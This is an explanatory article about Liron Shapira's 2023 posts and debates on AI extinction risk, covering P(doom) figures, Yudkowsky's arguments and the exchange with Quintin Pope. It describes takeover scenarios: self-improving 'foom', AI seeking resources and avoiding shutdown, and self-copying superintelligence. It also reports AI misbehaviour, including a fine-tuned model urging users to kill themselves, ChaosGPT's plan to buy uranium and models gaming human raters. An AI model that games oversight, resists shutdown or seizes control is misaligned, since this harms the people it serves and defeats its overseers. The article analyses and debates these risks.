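# Liron Shapira's posts and debates about AI extinction risk on X in 2023

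## Who Shapira was in 2023 and what the posts looked like

Liron Shapira is a software entrepreneur who spent 2023 arguing on X (Twitter until July of that year) that advanced AI may well kill everyone. He had no research position or credentials in the field. Most of his material was other people's: the week's news, warnings from people who had worked on the technology, and interviews with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to develop the case that AI will destroy humanity. Shapira also took part in live debates, some of them in X Spaces, the site's public audio conversations. In mid-2024 he turned this debating into a YouTube show and podcast, Doom Debates.

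Two terms come up constantly. Superintelligence means an AI far better than humans at reaching goals across nearly every domain. P(doom) is a person's estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some speakers count only human extinction as doom, while others include a world where people live on under a permanent dictatorship, so the same number can mean different things depending on who gives it.

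Shapira's day job was running Relationship Hero, a startup that sells dating and relationship coaching. Theo Jaffee interviewed him for a podcast in December 2023, introducing him in *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?* as the company's CEO and "one of Twitter's most prominent advocates for AI safety". Some of his followers had come for his attacks on crypto companies, and he still told Jaffee that blockchains have no use beyond cryptocurrency itself.

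Shapira was interested in AI long before he posted about it. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a 2025 conversation with the podcasters Eneasz Brodski and Steven Zuber, he recalled finding Yudkowsky's writing by chance in 2007, as a 20-year-old student. Yudkowsky was then posting daily on the blog Overcoming Bias, and those posts became the core of LessWrong, the community site he founded for discussing rationality and AI. In 2009 Shapira went to Yudkowsky's home once a week for about eight weeks to sit next to him and keep him working. He tells this story as a fan, which helps explain his posts. By December 2023 he was describing his own grasp of the theory as "undergraduate level" compared with Yudkowsky's, and he expected further thought to move him closer to Yudkowsky's view.

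For fifteen years, though, he had thought of the danger as something humanity would have to face eventually. That changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It seemed to him to reason flexibly and to have more or less solved the old philosophical puzzle of how symbols get their meaning. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing more powerful models. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, reported 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk. Many people were considering the question of extinction for the first time. Shapira (2026), in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, remembered them as "more suggestible" and more open-minded than the same audience a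 few years later.

The surviving record of the posts is incomplete. Typefully explains that any user can reply to a thread with a mention of the Thread Reader app and the word "unroll", and the app will save the thread as a web page. The saved threads are those that a reader chose to save, and single posts, which need no unrolling, are probably missing more often. The saved threads are therefore good evidence of how Shapira wrote, but not of how often he wrote about any one subject. The evidence for some of the most widely shared posts is his own recollection, years later, in a talk about how he came to start a show.

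### Yudkowsky in short form

On 21 February 2023 Shapira posted a 20-part thread about Yudkowsky's interview on Bankless, a crypto podcast. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had invited Yudkowsky on while ChatGPT was in the news, and he told them he expected AI to end the world. Adams was shaken enough to joke afterwards about needing counselling. Shapira cut the conversation into clips and notes so that people could follow the main claims without sitting through the episode. The interview suited him because he had been reading Yudkowsky since college and his followers knew him partly from arguments about crypto.

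The phrase "in the next 3 years" in the thread's opening was part of a question, so it doesn't count as a failed prediction, even though the three years ended in February 2026. Shapira did attach a date to his view in the interview with Jaffee in December 2023, when he gave 2040.

On 9 May he posted another Yudkowsky clip, on how an AI could kill people. Newcomers tend to ask about this early, and it is awkward to answer in a clip. A specific method is easy to picture but also easy to criticize, and a viewer who rejects it may reject the whole argument. Shapira's argument doesn't depend on any one method. He later told the writer Claire Berlinski that he couldn't predict exactly how doom would come about and would stick to why it seemed likely. A clip of Yudkowsky describing a scenario gives viewers an example without that caveat.

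Still, this was the most faithful kind of post he made, because viewers heard Yudkowsky himself and could listen to the full recording if they doubted the selection.

### Commenting on the news

Shapira endorsed the pause on 29 March, claiming to speak for the "median AI researcher". That claim can be roughly checked against the usual source for AI researchers' views on extinction, a survey by Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the median machine learning researcher's estimate of the risk in that survey as 5 to 10%.

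If the claim was that an ordinary researcher sees a real chance of catastrophe, the survey supports it. The median estimate was one in twenty, which is startlingly high for people judging their own field. But that researcher still thinks catastrophe is unlikely, and the estimate is far below Shapira's 50%. The survey came before the letter, so it doesn't show whether the median researcher wanted a six-month pause. A Stanford University survey published in April had a similar result. According to Bove, a large minority of its researchers, 36%, agreed that entrusting important decisions to advanced AI could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe".

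Survey figures of this sort were already drawing criticism that spring. In *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business*, Weiss-Blatt (2023) accused the makers of a popular talk, *The AI Dilemma*, of "freaking people out with dubious survey stats". She was criticizing the talk, not Shapira, but the same complaint could apply to anyone who cited the median researcher's answer.

He made a stronger argument on 2 April, in a thread accusing OpenAI of misusing the word "aligned". OpenAI had been describing GPT-4 as its most aligned model, mainly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A chatbot trained this way is more polite and useful, and it refuses more of the requests it ought to refuse. Yudkowsky and his readers had been using "alignment" for the much harder problem of getting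 an AI to pursue goals that people would still endorse once it was far more capable than they were. Success with chatbots might be a step towards solving that problem or might have little to do with it, but using one word for both makes it look as if progress has already been made on the harder problem.

The complaint has some support from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and worked on it from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he defended that work but urged readers to "reject a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress.'" He and Shapira disagreed about much, including how likely doom was, but they were close on this point.

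### Insiders' warnings

Christiano also appeared in the kind of post that Shapira remembers spreading most widely. These posts cited someone with standing in AI who had said something frightening, gave the person's credential and the quotation or number, and let readers draw the conclusion. They cited Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist, on 18 April, the head of alignment at OpenAI on 18 May, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on 7 October. Amodei's figure was a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe.

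Such posts work as testimony against interest. A company's chief executive has every reason to call the product safe, so a one-in-five chance of disaster from that quarter counts for more than the same number from a campaigner. The force of it varies with the speaker. Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had just published the pause letter, so nobody should have been surprised to find him worried. Amodei is the better witness. (A cynic can answer that talk of terrifying power is also good advertising, though 20% odds of disaster would be an odd thing to put on a brochure.)

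The post about Christiano is the easiest to check, because Christiano set out his estimates in unusual detail. Shapira recalled in 2026 that the gist of the post was that the man who used to lead safety at OpenAI had a P(doom) of 50%, so "the guy who's making all this cool new technology" thinks we might be doomed. The original 2023 wording may have been more careful.

Christiano did give that number, in his own Bankless interview in late April 2023. As Bove quoted him, he said "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. He also put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20%, and Bove's headline used that figure instead. Two people could therefore quote the same interview accurately but give readers risks that differ by a factor of about three.

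Christiano's written estimates from the same weeks explain the gap. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces them in full. "Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Estimate | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover; 9% in other ways, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
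| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% for the deaths without a takeover; 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

The 50% is evidently the bottom row's 46%, rounded up. Of those 46 points, 20 cover futures in which most humans die, including some in which a large minority survives. The other 26, more than half, cover futures in which most people are still alive ten years on but something has gone permanently wrong. The bottom row is also the vaguest. A commenter under Young's post objected that a dictatorship lasting a thousand years might still end well, and so belongs neither with the good futures nor with the irreversibly bad ones.

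Under a definition of P(doom) that includes comparable catastrophes, then, Shapira's 50% was a fair report. But a stranger who reads that the former head of safety puts doom at 50% will assume that Christiano sees an even chance of everyone dying, and Christiano's figure for anything like that was at most 20%. The short form also left out the condition that the period being estimated starts when human-level AI arrives. It also omitted Christiano's low confidence in his own numbers. He suggested treating them as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

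Shapira also overstated Christiano's credential. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, but he left in 2021 and by 2023 was running a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. He was no longer making the new technology, although his work on RLHF had gone into it. None of this makes the post dishonest. A 20% chance that most of humanity dies is alarming enough that Shapira could have posted that number with very little loss of effect.

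In July 2023, Oreskovic (2023) quoted Amodei on a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". The range in Shapira's October post is close to that, so it wasn't unusually pessimistic for Amodei. It is unclear what "go wrong" covers. Amodei later spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted this as including threats to whole societies and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. His estimate for human extinction alone must be lower than the headline figure, but we can't tell from these remarks how much lower.

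Shapira wouldn't have been much troubled by that. He told Jaffee that he didn't want to "nitpick 10 versus 50" and was happy to leave people at 10% if they could get that far. This is reasonable for his purposes, since a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance both call for drastic action, and the people he most wanted to reach put the chance near zero. It also explains why he was so relaxed in the posts about what each number measured.

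The choice of insiders is a bigger problem than the rounding. Yann LeCun, who had directed AI research at Meta for a decade, was an insider too, and that April he called the idea of an AI developing uncontrollable powers overnight "utterly impossible", as Bove reported. Alexander's list of estimates from people who take the danger seriously ranges from 2%, for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to above 90%, for Yudkowsky. A reader who met the experts only through posts like these would not have known how wide that range was. Shapira was openly an advocate, so perhaps balance was never his job, but expert testimony is weak evidence when one side chooses the experts.

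### The charge of fearmongering

Some people who accept the argument still dislike the posts. Brodski, who has been reading Yudkowsky for as long as Shapira has, told Shapira in their 2025 conversation that he had watched people take the prospect of doom to heart and find it harder to live, and had seen a few fall into deep depression. When Shapira asked whether he would give 95% of the world's population a 95% P(doom) if he could do it by snapping his fingers, Brodski replied, "Honestly, I might not."

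Shapira accepted the label of fearmonger. He said fearmongering has an undeservedly bad reputation, because when people are less afraid than the facts warrant, someone has to make them more afraid. He compared humanity to a patient with an infection and no fever. A fever is unpleasant but helpful, and he thought a frightened public would probably demand aggressive regulation of the AI companies. He called Brodski's mistake "recoil exaggeration", which means worrying so much about the kick of the gun that one forgets what the bullet does. He thought the people who fell apart were unrepresentative, because many of those first drawn to a message of doom were already looking for one, and a mainstream audience would take it more calmly.

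That last reply matters most, and neither man had evidence for it beyond the people he knew. Brodski partly conceded the point when he said that most people accept the bad news and get on with their lives, much as people did under the threat of nuclear war.

Zuber's worry was harder to answer. He said that a gun is useful to someone with a target, but that most listeners have none, and he doubted that he could become a useful safety researcher himself. Journalists were still making a version of this complaint in 2026. After a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic posted a warning that drew more than 150 million views, Fortune (2026) described a public left "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Shapira's answer was regulation, and some of his 2023 posts pointed towards it. His readers on 29 March at least learned of a specific demand they could support. The post about Christiano,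 as he retells it, gave readers a number but no way to act on it. Shapira himself joined the campaign group Pause AI before he started the show, and led the chants at its protests through a megaphone.

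## The argument for doom that Shapira defended

A post on X has room for a conclusion and perhaps one reason. Shapira gave the longer argument behind his posts in pieces through the year, then more fully in December 2023, in the Jaffee interview and in an essay on LessWrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained on behalf of the AI company Mechanize that its critics have no standard argument to respond to. That may be true of the movement as a whole, but Shapira's version is definite enough to number:

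1. As AI gets more capable, it converges on goal-to-action mapping, Shapira's phrase for the ability to take any goal and find actions that bring it about.
2. In such a system the machinery for achieving goals is large and the description of the goal is small, so a small change can redirect the whole thing.
3. Most goals, pursued by something far more capable than people, conflict with human survival.
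4. A system that is better than humans at reaching goals will find it useful to improve itself. Its capability then rises so fast that humans can no longer intervene, which Yudkowsky and his readers call foom.
5. Nobody will have learned by then how to give such a system a goal that people could live with.

Yudkowsky came up with the danger of arbitrary goals, the idea of foom, and the treatment of intelligence as a power to steer the future towards chosen outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined two of the technical names used below, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Shapira added the phrase "goal-to-action mapping" and a comparison with the history of computer chips.

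### Why AI would converge on pursuing any goal

Shapira made the claim about convergence on 10 May 2023 in a thread called "Seeing above the clouds". In December 2023, he gave his reasons in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with the broad abilities of a human mind.

Shapira expected AI to move towards "goal-complete" systems, his term for systems that accept an arbitrary goal and effectively steer the future towards it. He compared this to the computing industry's move from special-purpose circuits to Turing-complete chips, which can run any program. In 1976 the arcade game Breakout ran on circuits designed for that game, while today even a microwave oven contains a general-purpose chip that runs a small program to count down. Shapira thought a good observer could have predicted this change, because games and ovens were both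 processing information and the special circuits were a clumsy way to do it. He likened the objection that language models could only answer questions resembling their training data to pointing out in 1976 how little Breakout could do.

As a forecast of what companies would try to build, this has held up well. The comparison to Turing-completeness is weaker, and readers of the essay quickly found problems with it. One cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no search method does better than acting at random when averaged over every possible goal. Most possible goals are things like putting every atom in the universe in an exact position, which a genius can no more achieve than a monkey can. Shapira thought this objection was pedantic. He wanted a word for humans' ability to pursue a huge range of goals that other animals can't. He's right that humans have this ability,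 but unlike Turing-completeness, which has an exact definition, goal-completeness comes in degrees that depend on what counts as "effectively".

This matters because Shapira expects something to change abruptly when AI becomes general enough. A commenter under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, another LessWrong post, noted that even very simple systems cross the threshold for Turing-completeness, and there is no higher threshold after it. If generality in minds works the same way, today's models may already be general, and there may be no late jump. Shapira's essay mentions how easily systems become Turing-complete by accident as a sign that generality is hard to avoid, but this is also a reason to doubt that generality arrives late and all at once.

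A computer engineer raised a more practical objection. General-purpose chips won out because they were reliable, but engineers still don't trust them completely. The designer of a tankless water heater, for example, had added a thermal fuse in case the chip left the heat on. The engineer expected companies to treat a general AI the same way, by cutting it down to a narrow one before giving it control of anything important. Shapira replied that he saw no reason to expect general AI to be less reliable, and that people would use it because it would outperform narrow AI. Both predictions are empirical, and so far companies have acted more as Shapira predicted, since they routinely give general models access to browsers and code.

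### The shell script

The claim about small goals follows from the same comparison. If a short program can turn a general chip into an oven timer or a guidance computer, a short instruction can presumably turn a general goal-achiever into a doctor or a murderer. Shapira first told Jaffee that changing a single bit might be enough to do this. When asked for evidence from real neural networks, he weakened the claim to "a few sentences of English" and compared the situation to flying a nuclear bomb around on a plane, where several fail-safes prevent disaster but the detonator is still there.

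Shapira had no experiment to offer in 2023, but some evidence arrived later. In the 2025 conversation *Jim Babcock's Mainline Doom Scenario*, Babcock, a developer of the LessWrong site, described researchers who gave a model a little extra training to produce lists of numbers with edgy associations. The model became generally hostile and told unhappy users to kill themselves. That does look like a small change redirecting a large system, although it made the model nastier without making it more capable.

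Shapira's main example for Jaffee was a shell script, a short text file of commands that a computer carries out. In the example, a user asks a chatbot for a script that rents a server from Amazon, sets up a website that makes money, and sends the user the money. GPT-4 couldn't write one that worked, and Shapira said this was why it was not yet dangerous.

He argued that a chatbot could be dangerous even though it seems harmless because it only takes in and produces text. A system that could find a working answer to the request would have to be good at turning goals into actions, and an honest website is probably not the best way to make money. A clever enough system would notice that the script could start an agent that improves itself, or a virus that takes over other people's machines and holds them to ransom, even though the user never asked for anything evil. On this view, the barrier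 between a chatbot and something that destroys the world is tiny, and only the system's intelligence matters.

But the example conflates the script that would make the most money with the script a model would give someone who asked for some money. Any system that understands English well enough to write the script should also be able to infer that the user didn't want ransomware. Shapira would say that a system can infer this without caring about it, and that training by human approval won't make a superhuman system care. He debated this at length with the AI researcher Quintin Pope. The example shows that an innocent request could have a terrible answer, but not whether a model would give that answer, which depends on its training.

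Jaffee asked whether an AI could run a profitable website without being dangerous. Shapira acknowledged that there might be a middle period, "maybe GPT-5", when an AI would make a little money the way a hard-working amateur might, but he expected a few more breakthroughs to end that period.

People had already tested how thin the barrier was. In the spring of 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which prompted a GPT model to break a task into smaller ones and then to do each one. Shapira recalled in the conversation with Babcock that he had held his breath, because he thought this might be enough to doom everyone. The program lost track of its task. Somebody then told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy the world, and by Babcock's account it planned crank phone calls asking to buy uranium. Shapira could fairly answer that his claim was about a sufficiently intelligent chatbot, and GPT-4 wasn't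 one. Still, he admitted that he had expected a rather dim system with millions of thinking steps to get further.

### Why most goals would be fatal

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People often resist it because the cleverest people they know seem at least as kind as average. Peter Clarke, a podcaster, made a version of this objection in a live debate that Shapira held with an audience in Berkeley (*Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, 2026). He argued that a mind as rich as ours would come to value life. Shapira asked the audience to imagine an AI with the goal that all humans be dead. It compares the world with that goal and looks for actions that would remove any difference. Getting better at this search gives it no reason to drop the goal. Shapira's argument is hard to fault as a claim about what is possible.

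Orthogonality alone doesn't make AI dangerous, since an AI might want something harmless. The argument therefore adds instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Babcock again used money as the example. If an AI considered every strategy for increasing a bank balance and picked the one that produced the largest number, it would turn the Earth into a computer to store that number. Everyone would die, even though the AI had nothing against them. Shapira's own comparison was to a nice man who tramples ants on his way to do something nice.

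But in the bank balance example, the AI kills everyone because its goal has no upper limit and it pursues that goal without restraint. An AI with the goal of getting a hundred dollars by Friday would have much less use for the planet's resources.

Counting "most goals" is also a problem because developers don't pick an AI's goal at random from all possible ones. A challenger named Ishan pressed Shapira on this in Berkeley, arguing that a new neural network starts out blank, with no leaning towards killing anyone, and asking why anyone should assume that training only hides a hostile goal. Shapira answered with an analogy to the origin of life. Before life existed, an observer could have predicted that self-copying things would spread once they appeared, and Shapira thinks superintelligent programs that copy themselves will spread in the same way.

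This is a different argument because it doesn't require most goals to be deadly. One runaway replicator would be enough. That may make it the stronger of the two, but it needs its own evidence that such a replicator will appear and that nothing, including other AIs, will stop it. Shapira is also better off not relying on the claim that most goals are deadly. The natural reply to the "no free lunch" objection is that bizarre goals about the position of every atom don't matter, because nobody will ask for them. Anyone who gives that reply can't then count those goals to show that most goals are fatal.

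### Is foom a matter of logic?

Shapira told Jaffee that it was, and that he could draw it on a whiteboard. He could draw part of it. Being smarter helps with nearly any goal, so a good enough planner will include self-improvement in its plans, which is instrumental convergence applied to the agent's own mind.

Whether the planner can carry out the plan is an empirical question. Jaffee asked whether humans were fooming, which is awkward for Shapira's argument because humans are better at reaching goals than anything else on Earth and would love to be smarter. Shapira replied that augmenting a human brain is not straightforward, and that building AI is our slow way of fooming. This is a good answer, but it implies that an agent can see the use of self-improvement for a very long time without managing it.

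So he needed reasons to think it would be easy for an AI. He pointed out that the instructions for a human brain take up little room in the genome, that evolution took only a few steps to get from other apes to humans, and that heads might have kept growing if birth canals and food supplies had allowed it. He also described an "outcome pump", an imaginary device that always returns the action most likely to achieve a given outcome, and said that humans fall far short of it. These points make it plausible that much better minds than ours are possible and that the basic recipe is simple, but they are weaker evidence about how long the improvement takes. Shapira acknowledged that he might be wrong here, and said that hardware limits or some unexpected fact about computational complexity could stop a foom.

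### The estimate of 50% by 2040

Shapira put his P(doom) at 50% by 2040, and added that you could also call it 10 to 90%. He said the range reflected different scenarios, such as one where the world coordinates and stops AI, and another where everyone accelerates and an AI rapidly improves itself ("foom"). Anyone making a decision still needs a single number, and has to get it by weighting the scenarios. For example, giving equal weight to a scenario with a 10% chance of doom and one with a 90% chance would produce 50%.

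Jaffee paraphrased an objection from the physicist David Deutsch, roughly that people come up with a P(doom) just by picking a number between zero and one, not too close to either end. Shapira replied that most people would think 0.01% was too low, since there must be at least that much chance that foom is real. As the number rises, he argued, it stops seeming too low and starts seeming made up, and the best anyone can do is pick a number somewhere in between.

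This argument works against people who say 0.01%, but it doesn't justify 50%, because someone could settle on 2% without making any mistake it identifies. In his February 2026 talk, Shapira called anything below 10% "kinda crazy", but for a different reason: superintelligence was probably less than ten years away. He was more candid about the number that June, when he said that 50% was how he expressed his confidence that people who say 0.01% had made a serious error. Deutsch therefore has a point, because the 50% mostly means that Shapira thinks the question is wide open, and it doesn't matter whether the figure is 40%, 50% or 60%.

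Jaffee also suggested that such intuitions generally overestimate risk, since people had feared nuclear war for eighty years and it hadn't come. Shapira calculated that at a 1% risk each year, the chance of getting through eighty years is about 45%, so survival so far was roughly as likely as a coin landing heads. That's correct, but survival still shifts the odds by about two to one towards the view that the risk was negligible all along.

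Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, had put the risk from AI lower than Shapira did, and Jaffee said that their view had helped move Scott Alexander from 33% to 20%. Shapira lowered his own estimate by only "a few percent". He objected that their study dated from 2022, before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject, and that they relied on base rates, meaning how often similar things had happened before. He proposed a different base rate, how often the leading figures in a field warn about their own technology. He also doubted that superforecasters would have predicted the collapse of the crypto industry, which he had predicted because he thought its logic was faulty. His objection to the study's date is reasonable, but the crypto comparison is weak, since he knew of no tournament on the question and was guessing how superforecasters would have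 done.

### Agreement and disagreement with Yudkowsky

Jaffee gave Yudkowsky's P(doom) as 99.5%. Shapira defended this as an "on-model" probability, the one you get by assuming that Yudkowsky's theory is right. A first-ever rocket is very unlikely to reach orbit, and on that theory the first superintelligence is just as unlikely to go well. There is also an "off-model" chance that the theory is badly mistaken, and Shapira guessed that Yudkowsky would allow 1 or 2% for that. (Yudkowsky's overall figure would then be nearer 98 or 99%.)

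Shapira himself left far more room for the argument to be wrong. He said he accepted more or less the whole core argument, yet he put the chance of doom by 2060 at only 60%, perhaps 70%. The possibility of slow progress accounts for some of the remainder, and the rest has to be doubt about whether the argument is right. A reader who knew him from his posts might not have guessed that he had this much doubt.

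When Jaffee asked for concrete disagreements with Yudkowsky, Shapira could hardly find any. He was unsure about an old article in which Yudkowsky said people sometimes shouldn't use probabilities, and he thought dogs seemed conscious, which Yudkowsky denies. Neither point has much to do with doom. In June 2026 Shapira still agreed with Yudkowsky on "just about everything of import".

### The view in 2026

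In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira told Clarke in June 2026 that he put the probability of doom at 50% by 2050. In 2023 he had given the same probability by 2040. His 2023 figures would have implied a risk of roughly 55 to 60% by 2050, so the new estimate is slightly lower. He also defined doom more broadly than extinction, as the permanent loss of more than 99% of the value the future could have held.

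In the same conversation he put the chance of a foom in the next year or two at 10%. He gave a 40% chance that humanity would lose control of AI by the early 2030s and die or lose nearly everything as a result. Although foom was supposed to be how doom happens, the two figures are consistent because they cover different periods. A 10% risk every year adds up to 47% over six years, and a 10% risk every two years adds up to 27%.

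In his introduction to the conversation with Babcock, however, he did retract one view. Before ChatGPT, he would have expected less than a year between an AI passing the Turing test, which means passing for human in conversation, and a foom that ended human control. "But I'd have been wrong," he wrote. Both men were surprised that a model could reason very well over a few sentences and then fail at a long task.

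Models have since become much better at long tasks. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and writing the code for Shapira's money-making website is no longer the hard part. No foom has followed. In 2023 Shapira said that each new ability without a foom should make him slightly more optimistic, but that he would become much more optimistic only if an AI was a better chief executive or general problem solver than a human and still didn't foom. He also said he would relax for a couple of decades if progress turned out to need data centres a thousand times larger, or ideally a million times.

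By that standard the big update isn't due yet, and Shapira's test has become harder. In 2026 he wanted to see an AI told to make a billion dollars with no human input. He expects steady benefits until AIs can do such things better than people, and then "some kind of discontinuity". He calls this the Icarus curve, after Icarus, who flew well until his wings melted.

The trouble with the Icarus curve is that good news can't count for much against it. Shapira has at least said what would change his mind, so the charge of unfalsifiability in the title of Barnett and colleagues' paper doesn't quite fit him. But if he is right, the test he cares about most will come too late for anyone to use the result. The length of task that AI can manage has grown fairly smoothly, which is some reason to doubt that there will be a sudden break. Babcock answered that the field has had sudden jumps before, such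 as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and that one more of that size might be enough.

The record since 2023 counts more against Shapira's timing than against his view of where AI was heading. AI has moved towards general goal-pursuit, as he said it would, but the gap between a useful chatbot and a catastrophe has been far larger than "tiny" suggested. That gap gives people time to study systems that pursue goals fairly well before anyone builds one that does it better than humans do. We still don't know whether people will learn to choose the systems' goals in time, and Shapira's 50% now rests mainly on his guess that they won't.

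## Quintin Pope's objections and Shapira's replies

Shapira complained that debates about doom kept starting from scratch because the other side rarely knew the concepts. Quintin Pope was an exception. He had read Yudkowsky's main essays and several of his debates, found them unconvincing, and put his own P(doom) at 4%. In 2023 he was a fifth-year doctoral student in natural language processing at Oregon State University. He also worked on alignment, mostly through long essays on LessWrong, including one that went through Yudkowsky's Bankless interview claim by claim.

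Pope and Shapira argued first in writing on X and then aloud in an X Space in October 2023. The written exchange survives mainly because a critic of Shapira copied long stretches of it into a LessWrong comment. The quotations are probably accurate, but the critic chose which passages to include. A transcript of the Space came out in March 2026 with Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. The transcript skips about 25 minutes, including most of the exchange about the Moon landing, and many of its section headings are misplaced.

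### Perpetual motion and gas pressure

The thread was about a world in which billions of people have powerful AI and nobody is in overall control. Shapira called the idea that such a world could be safe "a kind of perpetual motion machine". Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the blueprints, because it would break the laws of thermodynamics. Shapira was claiming that he could similarly reject optimistic stories about AI without studying their details.

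Pope answered that no theory of AI was well enough supported to justify that. He said thermodynamics had overwhelming evidence behind it, and that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence were speculation by comparison. Shapira replied that both were "extremely simple logical deductions", and that someone who would believe them only after an AI had killed him had a poor way of forming beliefs. Pope said he was asking for evidence for the assumptions, not to see the world end. He thought the deductions were simple only until someone asked what they implied about the systems companies actually train.

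To show how a tidy argument of this kind can fail, he "proved" that air pressure is about to kill everyone indoors:

1. The gas particles in a room are equally likely to be in any possible arrangement.
2. The shape of the room rules out some arrangements, since no particle can be outside the walls, but it doesn't make any of the others more likely.
3. So a room of any shape is consistent with almost any pressure on any of its surfaces.
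4. People can survive only a tiny part of the range of possible pressures.
5. So everyone is almost certain to die, whatever room they choose.

The first four steps are true. The fifth mistakenly treats every possible pressure, rather than every arrangement of the gas, as equally likely. Almost all arrangements spread the gas evenly and produce the same ordinary pressure. Coin tosses work the same way. The number of heads in 1,000 tosses could be anything from 0 to 1,000, but more than 99% of the possible sequences have between 450 and 550 heads, which is only about a tenth of that range.

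Pope thought pessimists were wrong to conclude that an AI would probably have deadly goals just because most conceivable goals are deadly. Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and many different settings of those numbers produce the same behaviour. Most of the settings that fit the training data correspond to a few simple functions, which is why large networks work. Theorists had once argued that a very large network ought to fail on anything new, because it would pick more or less at random from the astronomical number of functions that fit the data. If goals behave the same way as functions, the risk depends on how many of the settings that training could reach have deadly goals, and Pope expected few of them to.

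This is more substantial than the complaint that developers don't pick goals at random, because it explains what determines the goals. But training might still narrow the possibilities to a handful of wrong goals.

Shapira's first reply, that people know the Earth's air pressure is safe because they understand the mechanism behind it, missed the point. Pope answered that he was showing how an argument with sound premises can still be worthless if the step from the mathematics to the world is faulty, not arguing that AI would be harmless because air is. Shapira then said that the gas argument does connect to the world and "just happens to be demonstrably false". Pope replied that its failure wasn't a matter of chance, since anyone who looked at the faulty step could have predicted it.

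Shapira could have developed his first reply further, though. Nobody could calculate a network's goals the way physicists calculate the pressure in a room, so Pope's belief that those goals would cluster somewhere safe was also a conjecture.

Shapira eventually conceded that his principles didn't make aligned AI impossible in the way that physics makes perpetual motion impossible. They made it "extremely improbable" unless people did a lot of precise work to pick out a good goal. Pope responded with six principles of his own about how training searches through parameters, two of which he marked as somewhat speculative, and asked Shapira to set out his. He also asked why Shapira's reasoning didn't rule out training a model to write grammatical English, which is also a tiny target among all the possible strings of text. Shapira answered with a four-part summary of his usual argument, running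 from easily swapped goals through foom to the conclusion that survival needs precise conditions nobody is on track to create. It didn't answer the question about English. (He could have said that people are able to check grammar, which is close to what he argued later in the Space.)

Pope said the four parts were specific assertions "relabeled as laws". No law of physics states that nuclear weapons are possible. Physicists derive that possibility from a general theory they have tested in many other settings, whereas the claim about foom describes one situation that nobody has observed. Pope admitted that his own six principles had far less support than the laws of physics, but researchers can at least test them on ordinary networks.

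The critic on LessWrong called Shapira "massively overconfident" and accused him of switching between a weak claim, that AI could be misaligned, and a strong one, that it almost certainly will be. Both charges are fair, judging by the thread. But the critic was hardly more careful, and went on to say that the arguments for doom were "basically entirely wrong". When another reader objected, the critic admitted asserting this without showing it.

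Shapira answered in the comments that it hadn't been a good debate, and that meeting the other side's standards would have taken him a lot of time. He also thought Pope had made a poor choice in writing replies that were "disproportionally long compared to mine". He said that a short post takes a broad view on purpose, and that Pope should have focused on fewer points at once. This is a weak defence of his argument, because a one-line claim about the laws of optimisation may need a page to answer. But it was a reasonable complaint about arguing on X, and Shapira had already proposed a 45-minute conversation instead.

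### Whether human feedback had solved alignment

Pope opened the Space by saying that alignment had probably been solved for a couple of years, thanks to RLHF and training on human demonstrations. He meant solved the way engineers in the 1960s had solved car suspension. A suspension from that decade would do badly in a modern high-performance car, but engineers knew how to keep improving it as cars got faster. He saw no reason for AI's capabilities to jump so far ahead that alignment methods would stop working.

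Shapira objected that RLHF needs a rater who can tell good from bad. Anyone can mark down a chatbot for supporting Hitler, he argued, but suppose GPT-10 offers a DNA sequence and asks whether to put it into an organism. The rater has no idea and says yes, the organism spreads and looks harmless, and two days later everyone dies. In December, Shapira gave Jaffee an everyday analogy, in which a clever student with a stupid teacher learns to pass the tests without learning what the teacher wanted. Jaffee suggested that checking a plan might be easier than making one. Shapira agreed that this helps with some problems, such as protein folding, but doubted that a person could read a hundred lines of intricate code from a superintelligence and know whether to run it.

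Shapira told Jaffee that OpenAI could "take the win" on GPT-4, since experts still knew better than the model and could correct it. A later essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, likewise calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but expresses great worry about future ones.

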